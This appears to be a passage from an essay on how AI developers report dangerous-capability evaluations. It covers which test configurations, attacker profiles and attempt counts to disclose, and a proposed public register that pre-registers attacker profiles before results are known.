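Readers of a safety report often cannot tell how hard the testers tried. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what developers had disclosed about their tests. Two developers named specific tools and gave the number of attempts on hacking challenges, 30 in one case and 12 in the other. The entries for others read "no tests reported" or "none mentioned".

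For the hypothetical model, a useful report would contain:

- every configuration the developer considered, marked as built, approximated or untested, with the reason;
- the attacker and builder profiles, including money, time and skill;
- the tools, context length, token budget and number of attempts in each test;
- the substitute used for each approximated retrofit, and the direction in which it probably errs;
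- the models used for comparison, and whether they received the same retrofits;
- the rule for delaying release, with the date on which the developer fixed it.

In this list, the developer would mark robot control as untested and full image training as estimated from a margin. Anyone who later builds either one would know that the developer's results don't cover it. Kapoor and colleagues also ask developers to state which safety work they have done and which they leave to the people who build on the model.

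Zhang proposes that an independent body keep a public register of attacker profiles and test results, arranged to show gaps. Developers would file the profiles before they knew the results, as medical researchers do with trial plans, which would make it harder to pick a profile afterwards to suit the results.

Attackers could also use a list of untested configurations to choose what to try. Wallace and colleagues faced a similar problem and published their methods only in outline, without the fine-tuned weights. A developer can likewise disclose that it never tested full image training, while withholding the test questions and any training recipe. Most of the retrofits are already public knowledge, so a capable attacker would learn little from the list.
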